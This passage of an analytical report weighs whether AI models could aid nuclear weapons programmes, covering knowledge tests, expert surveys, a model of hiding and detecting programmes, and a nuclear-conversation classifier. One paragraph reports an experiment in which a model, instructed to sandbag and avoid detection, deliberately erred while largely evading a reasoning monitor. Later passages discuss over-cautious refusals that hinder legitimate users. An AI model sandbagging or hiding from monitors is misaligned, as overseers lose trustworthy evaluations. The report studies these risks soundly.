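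Her reasoning about the classifier also applies to the tests. A model that has never seen a secret will probably fail a question about it. That failure shows that the secret was missing from its training data, as everyone had hoped, but reveals little about how else the model could help a weapons programme.

Failing a test is much stronger evidence that a model is harmless if the test covers the help a newcomer would actually want than if it mainly asks for secrets. As a made-up example, suppose a dangerous model, meaning one that could really help a newcomer, would fail a test on secret material 95 per cent of the time, and a harmless model would fail it 99 per cent of the time. Failure then multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 0.95/0.99, or 0.96, which barely changes them. Now suppose the test covers the help a newcomer would want, and a dangerous model would fail it only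 20 per cent of the time, while a harmless model would still fail it 99 per cent of the time. Failure then multiplies the odds by 0.20/0.99, cutting them to about a fifth.

Anthropic describes a broader purpose than checking for leaked secrets. Favaro says the NNSA was to find out whether AI models "could create or exacerbate nuclear risks". A model might do that without secret data, by explaining public material well or working out part of what that material omits. WIRED notes that the original nuclear science is about 80 years old. Only testers with security clearances could tell that a model had deduced something secret, and they would want to know before a hostile government did.

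This answer is good but limited. Khlaaf's premise is weak where a model can reason its way to a new result, but much stronger for knowledge that people gained from explosive tests and years of factory work. Who is right about the NNSA's tests depends on what the testers asked, and neither the agency nor Anthropic has published enough for an outsider to judge.

### Why a score does not measure the ability to build

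OpenAI's assessment of o1 in biology shows that a model can give good answers without enabling non-experts to act on them. OpenAI asked 46 biologists to compare the unrestricted model's answers on biological threats with answers written by human experts. The biologists preferred the model's answers for accuracy 75 per cent of the time, and for how easily they could be carried out in a laboratory 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that o1 did not enable non-experts to create a biological threat, because that takes hands-on skills a model cannot replace. The later trial with novices supports that conclusion, as access to language models made no significant difference to the main result.

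Multiple-choice questions are an especially easy test because they state the problem and include the correct answer among the options. People working on a real project have to notice that they have a problem, describe it accurately, and recognise a good answer when they get one. The novices in the biology trial often failed at this stage, before their manual skill mattered.

A test score is also an average, whereas a project can fail because of one mistake. If a project depended on ten independent answers and an adviser got each right 70 per cent of the time, all ten would be right only about 3 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent accuracy, all ten would be right about 60 per cent of the time. A competent team would do better than this, because it would catch some of the errors and ask again. An improvement in a test score can therefore matter much more, or much less, than one would expect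 from its size, depending on how well users can check the answers. Even a model with a perfect score would not bring them any closer to having fissile material.

Scores can also understate what a model knows. GPT-6 Astra got 63 per cent on a 60-question biology test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, well below the experts' 80 per cent, but it had declined to answer many of the questions fully. When OpenAI counted those as correct to get an upper limit, the score rose to 90 per cent. The true figure lies between the two, so the model could be either worse or better than the experts on this test.

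A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous subjects, and its accuracy fell from 85 to 69 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of those made by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model was following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that models sandbag on their own initiative. But OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to reliably catch a model that did, and a test of nuclear knowledge that relies on a model's answers would have the same weakness.

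## What do experts and formal models expect AI to change?

Tests can measure a language model's knowledge, but not how much AI would help a real weapons programme over the next ten years. To estimate that, governments have to rely on expert judgement and on mathematical models whose inputs also come from judgement. In two of the most detailed assessments, both published in September 2025, Bajema and Zarka asked weapons specialists how much easier AI would make it to build weapons, and Allison and Herzog modelled how much easier it would make it for a state to hide its programme.

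### A survey of weapons specialists

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the part of the US Defense Department that works against weapons of mass destruction, sponsored Bajema and Zarka's year-long study. The researchers used the literature and some interviews to write a survey of about 150 questions on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Respondents answered only the parts they knew about, rating statements on a scale, and could add comments. Each of the main nuclear questions received between 20 and 42 answers. People from government, universities and industry then discussed the results at a workshop and imagined how the next five to ten years might go.

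The respondents broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser". It may speed up a programme that already has capable people, money and equipment, but it does not bring a beginner to the same level. For nuclear weapons, Bajema and Zarka concluded that AI does not significantly reduce the overall cost or risk of a programme, because it cannot produce fissile material or replace experience with complex equipment. Many of the experts they interviewed said that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions is probably in no position to use the answers. This slightly overstates the point, since every expert once needed basic questions answered, but it is consistent with the biology trial in which novices got answers and still failed at the laboratory work.

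According to the study's main text, AI would most help states with strong expertise and resources, especially those that can train it on their own secret data. The appendix adds that countries newly seeking a weapon may gain more than established nuclear powers, which perfected their designs long ago. If both are right, the biggest gain would go to a state with good engineers and a strong industry but no weapon. If Kemp is right that most such states could already build one, AI would matter to them mainly if they decided they wanted one.

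Even a capable state might not find AI very useful. Bajema and Zarka point out that scientists solved many of the scientific problems decades ago with older methods, so AI may offer only marginal improvements. The people who build advanced AI systems also rarely work in the same institutions as nuclear engineers, and bureaucracies are slow to bring them together. Teams may even need new tacit knowledge to work with AI, much as American weapon designers had to learn which parts of their codes to trust.

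Weaker governments and terrorist groups might not use AI. Some interviewees complained that risk analysts overestimate attackers' originality, when most attackers prefer methods they already know. Aum Shinrikyo experimented with unfamiliar weapons, but few groups have done the same.

The survey has serious limits as evidence. Bajema and Zarka report that "most" respondents agreed with a statement, or that there was a consensus, without giving percentages. Only 20 people responded. If 12 of 20 randomly chosen specialists agreed with a statement, the true level of agreement among all specialists could be anywhere from about 39 to 78 per cent. These specialists were not randomly chosen. Most came from the United States and its allies, and the researchers deliberately favoured government advisers because they considered much of the literature speculative. That was reasonable, but advisers who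 read the same reports and attend the same meetings may make the same mistakes.

The respondents were also judging AI as it stood in 2025 or earlier. More reliable models would weaken some of the study's cautious conclusions about novices, but not those about fissile material.

### A model of hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog's model scores a state's capability to evade detection and the capability of inspectors and intelligence agencies to detect it. The Relative Advantage Index is the evasion score minus the detection score, so a positive index means the state has the advantage and a negative one means the detectors do. Evasion starts at 20 and detection at 50, so the index starts at −30.

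Evasion improves smoothly in the model, because companies keep improving AI and other civilian technologies for their own reasons. It follows an S-shaped curve:

*E*(*t*) = 120 / (1 + 5e⁻ᵍᵗ)

Here *t* is the number of years from the start and *g* is the growth rate. At the start the formula gives 120/6, or 20. After many years it approaches 120, a cap that represents physical limits AI can't remove, such as the supply of material.

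Detection improves in steps because governments have usually improved it after a crisis, as they did with the Additional Protocol. In the ordinary case, detection rises by 5 points in year three and by 4 points in year seven.

In the slow-growth case, Allison and Herzog set *g* at 0.23, based on the spread of technologies such as 3D printing and commercial satellite imagery. Evasion catches up with detection when *E* reaches 55, the level of detection between years three and seven. At that point, 1 + 5e⁻ᵍᵗ equals 120/55, or about 2.18, so e⁻ᵍᵗ is 0.236, *gt* is 1.44, and *t* is 1.44/0.23, or about 6.3 years.

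A second formula turns the index into a chance of detection:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(0.4 × index))

The 0.1 gives detectors at least a 10 per cent chance of finding a secret programme, however far behind they fall. The next table applies both formulas to the slow-growth case.

| Year | Evasion | Detection | Index | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 | −30 | Almost 100% |
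| 5 | 46 | 55 | −9 | 97% |
| 6.3 | 55 | 55 | 0 | 55% |
| 8 | 67 | 59 | +8 | 14% |
| 10 | 80 | 59 | +21 | 10% |

In the model, the chance of detection falls sharply between years five and eight. Detectors catch nearly every attempt before the lines cross and only about one in ten afterwards. Allison and Herzog assume that states make 0.05 secret attempts a year, or one every 20 years. About 3.7 years of the decade remain after the crossing, so the expected number of undetected attempts is roughly 3.7 × 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.17, which matches their full calculation.

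They repeat the calculation for two faster rates of AI growth. At the medium rate, evasion doubles about every 25 months, the time between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. At the fast rate, it doubles every seven months, as some measures of AI ability have recently done. They also consider heavy investment in detection, with three larger upgrades in years one, three and six. Finally, they consider a version in which more states make attempts because evasion is easier, and the rate of attempts can rise to four times its normal level once evasion is far ahead of detection. The last four columns give the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years.

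| AI growth | Lines cross after | Ordinary detection | Heavy investment | Opportunity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 6.3 years | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Medium | 4.4 years | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Fast | 1.1 years | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

An expected 0.17 undetected attempts in the decade means about a 16 per cent chance of at least one, and an expected 1.44 means about a 76 per cent chance. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments can contain the risk from moderate AI progress by investing early in detection. If progress is fast, they think better detection will not be enough, and governments would have to restrict the technology or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

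### How much the results depend on the assumptions

Nobody has measured the two starting scores, and they have no unit. Allison and Herzog chose 20 and 50 to represent a general view that detection is comfortably ahead, and they present the index as an aid to thinking, not a forecast. They describe the results as stable if the starting gap changes by 20 per cent. But if detection starts at 56 instead of 50, which widens the gap by that much, the slow-growth result falls by about a third. The result depends almost entirely on when the lines cross, and that date depends on these scores.

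The ranking of the three cases is more robust, but only because the assumptions guarantee it. AI growth raises evasion every year, while detection follows a fixed timetable regardless of how good AI has become. Allison and Herzog describe several ways AI already helps analysts and inspectors, but inspectors in the model don't benefit from a better language model unless a government pays for an upgrade.

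The first column of results also has a ceiling of 0.45 undetected attempts, however capable AI becomes, because it is based on ten years of attempts at 0.05 a year, each with at most a 90 per cent chance of escaping detection. Fast growth already produces 0.40, so even an overnight leap in AI would add only 0.05. The much larger figure of 1.44 depends on the political assumption that states will make more attempts. Allison and Herzog say they based this assumption on plausibility rather than precedent, and that it strongly influences the outcome.

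Their normal rate has better support. They assume that about ten technically advanced states each have a 0.5 per cent chance of starting a secret programme in any year, or 0.05 new programmes a year in total. They check this against the secret programmes discovered since 1991. Excluding two that began earlier, there have been two in 34 years, or about 0.06 a year. This counts only discovered programmes, so the true rate may be higher.

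Allison and Herzog's printed mathematics contains some errors. They give the formula for the chance of detection twice, with opposite signs. The earlier version makes detection more likely as the hiding state gets further ahead, which contradicts the text. It would give 0.32 undetected attempts for slow AI growth and 0.05 for fast growth. The later version, used above, comes within about 0.01 of all three published results, so the simulations evidently used it or something very close.

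The published figures for opportunity fit the formula less well. With the paper's values, the formula gives about 1.34 for fast growth and 0.42 for medium growth, but the published table lists 1.44 and 0.36. A curve twice as steep reproduces both published figures, and the ranking is the same with either curve.

Allison and Herzog make a more consequential slip about the detection floor. They write that raising it from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the fast-growth cases, and they recommend this as one of the most effective things governments could do. By their own formula, once evasion is far ahead, the change would cut the share of attempts that escape detection from 90 to 85 per cent, which reduces the risk by only about 6 per cent.

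They also say they chose the steepness of the detection curve to match an IAEA target of about 90 per cent detection. But the chance of detection at the starting gap is almost 100 per cent, and it falls to 90 per cent only when detection leads by about five points. Secret programmes are therefore almost always detected in the model's early years, whereas the IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret programme before 1991.

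The case for heavy investment also depends on ending the calculation after ten years. With slow AI growth, the three large upgrades keep detection ahead of evasion for the whole decade, and the expected number of undetected attempts falls to 0.003. But by the end of the decade evasion is only about two points behind, and it overtakes detection roughly four months later. If the calculation runs for 15 years with no further upgrades, the expected number rises to about 0.2. The investment delays the crossover by about four years if AI growth is slow, nearly three years if it is medium, and only four months if it is fast. A government would have to keep investing to delay it further.

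In the model, an attempt can be discovered only at the moment it begins. Real programmes last for years and can be discovered later. If the minimum 10 per cent chance of discovery applied each year, a programme that took 17 years, Hymans's average for successful projects begun since 1970, would escape discovery about one time in six, rather than nine times in ten. A programme that began in year eight would also probably not produce a weapon within the decade. The published figures therefore do not predict how many new nuclear states there will be.

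Allison and Herzog's model also reveals little about AI's effect on the tacit knowledge barrier. They expect AI to pass on tacit knowledge, but their evasion score combines that gain with the effects of every other technology, so it can't be measured separately. The attempt rate is based on ten states that already know how to produce fissile material, so for them the model covers whether they could hide work they can largely do already. It includes no state like Libya, which lacked the people to use what it bought, and it doesn't cover terrorist groups.

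### The industry's view of nuclear material

The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) comes closer to the terrorist case. The forum, an industry body that leading AI developers founded to work on safety, held workshops in 2025 with the Vienna research centre that published Bajema and Zarka's study. Participants considered whether AI could help people steal nuclear material from civilian sites or sabotage those sites. They left out weapon-making because it is hard to study without nuclear expertise and classified information.

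The Frontier Model Forum found that AI might make existing threats worse, but probably would not create new ones. The nuclear field has physical barriers and long-established security practices that biology and computing lack, and the forum thinks these substantially reduce the risk. It says the main obstacle for a malicious group is "access to high-quality nuclear material rather than hazardous nuclear knowledge". It calls its findings preliminary and says it is inherently difficult to determine whether AI could substantially increase the risk.

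Companies that sell AI have an interest in the finding that the main obstacle is getting usable material, which their products don't supply. The history does support this finding, since Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both failed to get such material. But the workshops did not examine how much knowledge a group would need once it had the material, so the remark about knowledge is the participants' general opinion.

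The workshops are relevant to the worked example with invented numbers, in which a non-state group's chance of success could be no higher than its chance of getting material. If AI weakened the security around the material, that limit would rise. The Frontier Model Forum raises this possibility but does not estimate how large the effect would be.

### Disagreement about the future

Later assessments largely agree with earlier ones. More than 100 specialists met at Asilomar, California, in April 2026 to discuss AI and nuclear and biological weapons, and Herzog and colleagues reported afterwards that AI would affect nuclear and biological threats differently. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, called the material constraints on nuclear weapons "considerable". They considered it legitimate to fear a "bomb in a cave", where AI might help a terrorist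 group or a weak state overcome the material and organisational barriers, but they did not want this fear to dominate the discussion. They thought AI could eventually help technically advanced states that want a weapon.

Shaw and colleagues cite Allison and Herzog for that last claim, so it adds no new evidence. Herzog co-wrote both articles and, like Bajema, works at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California. The centre also organised the Asilomar meeting and helped found the Vienna institute behind the workshops. Four assessments from such a small group should not count as four independent opinions, though its members do disagree with one another.

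| Assessment | Basis | AI so far | AI in future | Whom it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bajema and Zarka | Interviews, survey, workshop | Helps capable programmes, leaves the main barriers standing | Could enable new capabilities within five to ten years | States, and to a lesser extent non-state groups |
| Allison and Herzog | Mathematical model with assumed values | Detection probably still ahead | Could let states hide programmes | Technically advanced states |
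| Frontier Model Forum | Workshops | Physical barriers and security greatly reduce the risk | Could worsen existing threats | Groups that might attack civilian sites |
| Shaw and colleagues | Conference and literature | Limited, but the limits may mislead | Could eventually help advanced states | States more than terrorists |

None of these assessments finds that AI has already removed the main barriers to a nuclear weapon, and those that compare users by skill predict that skilled users will gain more than beginners. The disagreement about what AI can do today is narrow. Allison and Herzog write that it can automate the transfer of tacit knowledge, while Bajema and Zarka think it can record some of what experts know but cannot supply their dexterity or their judgement when something goes wrong.

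The larger disagreement is about how quickly progress in AI turns into progress in a weapons programme, so experts who accept the same AI forecast could still disagree about proliferation. In their medium and fast cases, Allison and Herzog assume that the ability to hide a programme grows about as fast as AI. Bajema and Zarka expect scarce data, physical work and slow organisations to hold back AI's effect on a programme, and Montgomery expects AI to have little net effect.

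In Allison and Herzog's slow case, language models level off at about the ability of a capable graduate student. Since 2025, models have passed that point by producing new results in mathematics. The slow case's growth rate for a state's ability to hide a programme could still be right, because nobody has shown that this ability improves in step with AI's ability in mathematics.

Bajema and Zarka named three developments that could overturn their assessment. AI might be combined with capable robots, it might master the basic laws of physics, chemistry and biology, or it might match human knowledge in every field and begin to advance science by itself. AI has begun to advance mathematics, but mathematical proofs don't require manufacturing. Robots that could do skilled work without an expert beside them would threaten the tacit knowledge barrier more directly, though they would still need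 fissile material to work on.

Large civilian engineering projects may provide better evidence than further knowledge tests of AI models. Bajema and Zarka would gain support if AI shortens the design work but construction, repairs and management take as long as before. If whole projects finish in a fraction of the usual time, Allison and Herzog's faster cases will look more plausible, at least for states with comparable industry.

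## What can model safeguards and control of nuclear material each prevent?

AI developers have to decide now how much their models should help people who ask about nuclear weapons, although evidence from large engineering projects will take years to arrive. Governments have been making similar decisions about uranium and plutonium since the 1940s. Model safeguards restrict advice and material controls restrict access to uranium and plutonium, so the two would be affected very differently if good advice became easy to get.

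### The classifier Anthropic built with the NNSA

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier that it built with the NNSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories. The classifier labels conversations about nuclear subjects as concerning or benign.

The NNSA and Anthropic could not share everything they knew, because the NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' private conversations. Anthropic reports that, after a year of red teaming Claude, the NNSA drew up a list of risk indicators, signs that separate possible weapons work from talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it and build a classifier from it. To test the classifier, Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic made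 changes, and they repeated the process.

Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, considers such a classifier pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. But indicators of this kind could reveal a worrying purpose in a conversation that contains only public facts. A more serious limitation is that the list presumably omits any indicator the NNSA thought too sensitive to share.

In the published test, the classifier labelled 96.2 per cent of prompts correctly. It caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms, so all its errors were concerning prompts that it missed. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first reported these errors as harmless conversations that the classifier had flagged, but Axios later corrected the article.

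### What the test figures imply

The three percentages are enough to work out what the test contained. If *c* is the share of prompts that were concerning, the classifier's overall accuracy is

0.948*c* + (1 − *c*) = 0.962

so 0.052*c* = 0.038, and *c* is about 0.73. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear* gives the number of artificial prompts as more than 300. If the percentages cover a set of about that size, roughly 220 prompts were concerning and 80 were benign, and the classifier missed 11 or 12 of the concerning ones.

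The classifier's record of no false alarms therefore rests on about 80 harmless conversations. If the true false-alarm rate were *f*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 80 conversations would be (1 − *f*)⁸⁰. That chance is about 5 per cent when *f* is 3.7 per cent, so at the usual 95 per cent confidence level the test cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 4 per cent on harmless conversations of the kind tested.

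An error rate of that size would be hard to notice in a test where most prompts are concerning, but in real use almost everyone who asks about nuclear subjects has an innocent reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of a million nuclear conversations are concerning and the classifier catches 95 of them.

| True false-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are concerning | Benign test prompts, all labelled correctly, needed to rule out a higher rate |
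|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | About 37,000 | 1 in 390 | About 80 |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 1 in 12 | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 1 in 2 | About 30,000 |

The real rate may well be far below 3.7 per cent, since a question about a reactor physics exam or a bone scan looks nothing like weapons work. But showing this would take a much larger set of harmless prompts.

Anthropic did find false alarms when it used the classifier on real conversations. Events in the Middle East had brought nuclear weapons into the news, and the classifier flagged some people who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled these as harmless because it had more context. Anthropic gives no error rate for the two tools combined. If the second tool cleared 99 in 100 false alarms and kept every correct flag, the 37,000 false alarms in the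 worst row of the table would fall to 370. A small team could review the remaining flags, about one in five of which would be concerning.

Anthropic's main evidence that the classifier catches the prompts it should comes from its own red teamers. Some of them tested Claude with deliberately concerning prompts without knowing that the classifier was on, and it flagged those prompts. This was a fair blind test, but professionals had written the prompts to look dangerous. The company reported no count of real misuse attempts, possibly because there were very few.

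The classifier can also flag only the conversations it reads. Anthropic announced it as an "experimental addition" running on a percentage of Claude's traffic. Even established classifiers can have gaps in coverage. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on some contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. A better detection rate would not have prevented this administrative failure.

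Monitoring a model's conversations might still warn the authorities about a group before it tries to obtain nuclear material, which a guard at a uranium store cannot do. Al-Qaeda sought advice from a retired Pakistani nuclear scientist without, as far as anyone knows, having usable material. A group that put the same questions to a monitored model might be detected at that stage. A long project would also produce many conversations, any of which might be flagged. How much this helps depends on whether the developer notices a flag, judges it correctly and tells someone who can act.

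### The order to stop using Claude

The partnership between Anthropic and the NNSA was voluntary, and six months after it was announced, it ran into a dispute over military use of Claude. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that on 27 February 2026 President Trump told all US agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

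The NNSA has to run Claude to test it, so the order appeared to cover the agency's work. A week later, an agency spokesperson said the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology", according to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026).

Within a month of the order, in late March, Judge Rita Lin barred agencies from carrying it out while the case continued, according to RANE's *U.S. Federal Judge Temporarily Blocks Trump Administration's Punitive Actions Against Anthropic* (2026). CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that on 27 August she permanently barred the administration from enforcing its measures to cut Anthropic off from the federal government. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, Weinger (2026) reports that she called the measures "illegal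 and baseless" and says the government is expected to appeal.

A related case went against Anthropic. The Pentagon had also declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label it usually reserves for firms from hostile countries. Two courts were involved because the Pentagon acted under two separate statutes, according to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation it was reviewing. The judges were divided, and their ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider.

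The appeals court's ruling concerns the Pentagon. The NNSA is part of the Energy Department, but the ruling could still cause difficulties because the national laboratories that helped build the classifier also work for the Pentagon. Judge Lin's ruling removes an obstacle but does not require the NNSA to continue testing Claude. It is not publicly clear whether the agency has resumed testing or ever fully stopped.

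Anthropic can run the classifier without the government's help, since it already has the list of indicators. Ending the partnership would do more harm to any updates to the list and to the testing of new models against classified knowledge, which the company could not replace. In a post about a different project, Anthropic lists the classifier among its past work with the Energy Department, so the joint development may have already ended.

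The compliance framework that Anthropic publishes under a California law still covers nuclear weapons. But Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, summarises the company's findings on catastrophic risk under two headings, chemical and biological weapons and autonomous AI, with no entry for nuclear weapons. For biological weapons, the company lists as safeguards real-time classifiers, controls on who gets exemptions, payments to people who report weaknesses, and security against theft of the model.

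### Other developers and open-weight models

Anthropic offered its approach to other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, which it founded with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt it. More than a year later, there is no public evidence that any has. The forum's page on its nuclear work, *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, links to a news story about the classifier but names no company that uses it. The forum publishes on this subject only after experts have reviewed the material for hazards, so a company could have adopted the classifier quietly, and users of other models and governments cannot tell whether any has.

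Even if every member adopted the classifier, it would not cover open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer of such a model does not see users' conversations, so it cannot screen them with a classifier, and it cannot recall the model once people have downloaded it. If an open-weight model gives advice as good as a monitored one, monitoring no longer keeps that advice from anyone with the equipment to run the open-weight model. A government with a weapons programme could run it on its own computers.

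One safeguard that can stay with an open-weight model after release is to leave sensitive material out of its training data, so that the model never learns it. In its January 2026 update, the Frontier Model Forum lists this as an option and points to work by the UK AI Security Institute on filtering training data for open-weight models. The Forum considers the approach promising but its effectiveness an open research question.

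Filtering training data is hard to apply to nuclear weapons. Properly classified documents should not be in the data already, and most of what remains is physics and engineering that reactor designers and hospital physicists also need. Removing it would make a model bad at science. The forum similarly finds it difficult to identify nuclear security knowledge that is harmful by itself, unlike in biology or chemistry. A developer could remove the small number of public documents that deal closely with weapons, but a capable model would still have general science to reason from, much as the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment did. Anyone could also still read those documents on the open web without AI.

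### The cost to legitimate users

Far more people work with nuclear science than have ever worked on a weapon. They include reactor engineers, radiologists, students, inspectors and arms control negotiators. A cautious model probably hinders policy specialists and historians most, because weapons are their subject. The false alarms over news from the Middle East are consistent with this.

The harm from a mistaken flag depends on what happens next. If the flag leads only to a second check in the background, the user loses some privacy and may never know. If the model refuses, or passes the question to a weaker one, the user loses the help. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that general safeguards on one of the company's strongest models send queries on some topics to a less capable model. It reports that these safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests and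 trigger in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. They were designed for areas such as cybersecurity, so the figure can't be used as an estimate for nuclear questions, but it gives some idea of how much interruption a developer will accept for a risk it takes seriously.

I think the case for refusing harmless requests as a precaution is weaker for nuclear weapons than for biological ones. Withholding advice from a non-state group that has no fissile material, and no prospect of any, prevents very little. A nuclear explosion would be so terrible that even a minute reduction in its probability could justify refusing many homework questions if there were no other way to get that reduction. But a developer can instead review flagged conversations in context, and refuse only in the few cases that still look dangerous.

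Overly cautious models can also make nuclear sites less safe. The Frontier Model Forum expects AI to help operators predict which equipment in a plant needs maintenance, and a model that avoids nuclear topics cannot help with this. Developers could give known professionals fuller access. Anthropic already does this in cybersecurity, where it offers a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers a version of Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. Nuclear operators would be easy to identify because governments license them, but students and journalists would not qualify for this access.

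### Guarding the material and having less of it

Physical protection guards against theft of nuclear material whether or not the thief had help from AI. The forum's update describes the two principles on which operators base this protection. "Defence in depth" means putting several independent layers around anything worth stealing, so that a single failure isn't enough for a theft to succeed. The layers are meant to detect an intruder and then delay him until help arrives. The "graded approach" means giving the strictest protection to the most sensitive targets, such as material that could be used in a weapon.

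Physical protection relies partly on outsiders not knowing how a particular site is protected. The civilian nuclear industry has long been open with the public about safety and operations. The forum thinks this openness carried less risk when people had to request documents and read through them by hand, and it suggests limiting the sensitive information that models can draw on. The drawback is that people who live near a reactor have good reason to want to know how the operator runs it.

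Because a malicious group's main obstacle is getting suitable nuclear material, the forum concludes that testing and strengthening nuclear sites may be a better focus than the abilities of AI models. The history of Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda also supports this conclusion.

Reducing stocks goes further than guarding them. Governments can turn surplus enriched uranium into reactor fuel that can't be used in a weapon, and research reactors can run on this kind of fuel. Once a site holds no weapons-usable material, its safety no longer depends on alert guards, honest managers or continued funding.

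Which sites a government clears can matter more than how much material it removes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 sites hold material. Ten are badly run, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing some in a given year. The other 90 are well run, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance. The expected number of losses is 0.01 a year from the ten badly run sites and 0.0009 from the other 90 combined. Clearing the ten would cut expected losses by about 92 per cent, even if they held only a small fraction of the material.

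Reductions in weapons-usable material are limited because nuclear-armed states keep it for their weapons and some navies use it to fuel ships. The United States and Russia hold most of the world's stock, so large reductions depend on those two governments.

### Inspections, export controls and AI for detection

Guards protect nuclear material from thieves, but they work for the government that owns it, so IAEA safeguards address diversion by the government itself. Better advice from AI would not change how much plutonium is missing from a state's accounts, so checking those accounts would still work, although advice could speed up the state's work after it has broken the rules.

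The AI industry's demand for electricity may also affect control of nuclear material. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) criticises initiatives to relax long-established nuclear safety practices so that companies can build plants faster, and the use of generative AI to speed up licensing. Its criticism is mostly about safety, but more plants, and new kinds of plant, would also give inspectors more material to account for. Their budgets might not grow to match.

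Export controls cover both equipment and technical information. Controls on information would be much less useful if a model could supply an equivalent. Controls on equipment would still work against a country like Libya, which could make very little for itself, but they would be less effective against a country with good engineers. If Kemp is right that nearly all states could already build a basic centrifuge without foreign help, equipment controls have had this limitation for decades.

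AI may also help the people looking for secret programmes. The US National Academies' webinar announcement, *Artificial Intelligence, Proliferation Resistance, and Security by Design*, lists several possible uses, including monitoring nuclear materials and facilities and informing how inspectors apply safeguards. Another is using a "digital twin", a detailed computer model of a plant, to study a new reactor before it is built. Designers could then see where material would be hard to track while the plans are still cheap to change. The webinar was also to consider the risks of relying on AI for such work.

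One of those risks is false alarms, which also affect Anthropic's classifier. Nearly everything an inspector's camera records is innocent. If a program reviewed a million images and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, it would produce 10,000 false alarms, perhaps with no real violation among the images. Inspectors can handle this better than an AI company can, because they have years of ordinary footage to test the program on, know what each camera should show, and can often visit the site. These advantages don't apply to places a state has not declared, where analysts have to rely on satellite images, trade records and news reports.

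### If good advice were freely available

We can test which protections depend on technical advice being scarce by assuming that anyone could get reliable advice from an AI system that no developer supervises. This assumption is stronger than today's evidence supports.

| Measure | What it acts on | Would it still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on a monitored model | Conversations on one company's service | As a source of warnings, perhaps; as a way of withholding advice, hardly at all |
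| Filtering of training data | What one model learns | Very little, once another model can supply the same help |
| Physical protection | Access to material | Yes, though secrecy about sites might count for less |
| Reducing stocks | How much material exists, and in how many places | Yes, completely |
| IAEA safeguards | States' nuclear material and activities | Yes, but other governments might have less time to act on a warning |
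| Export controls | Equipment and technical information | Partly, and best against states with little industry |
| AI used for detection | Signs of theft or secret work | Yes, and it may improve as AI does |

Model safeguards are most useful before advice on building nuclear weapons becomes freely available. They can delay access for people who can use only monitored models, which could give governments time to remove or secure nuclear material at more sites. Building a classifier is much quicker than persuading another country to give up its enriched uranium, so the two efforts need not compete for the same people or money.

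States are harder to stop than non-state groups under this assumption. A government that owns fissile material, or can make it, has no guards to get past, and it can expel inspectors, as North Korea did. The remaining measures work by giving other governments time to negotiate, apply sanctions or threaten force. In Allison and Herzog's model, even heavy investment in detection added little time when AI progressed fast.
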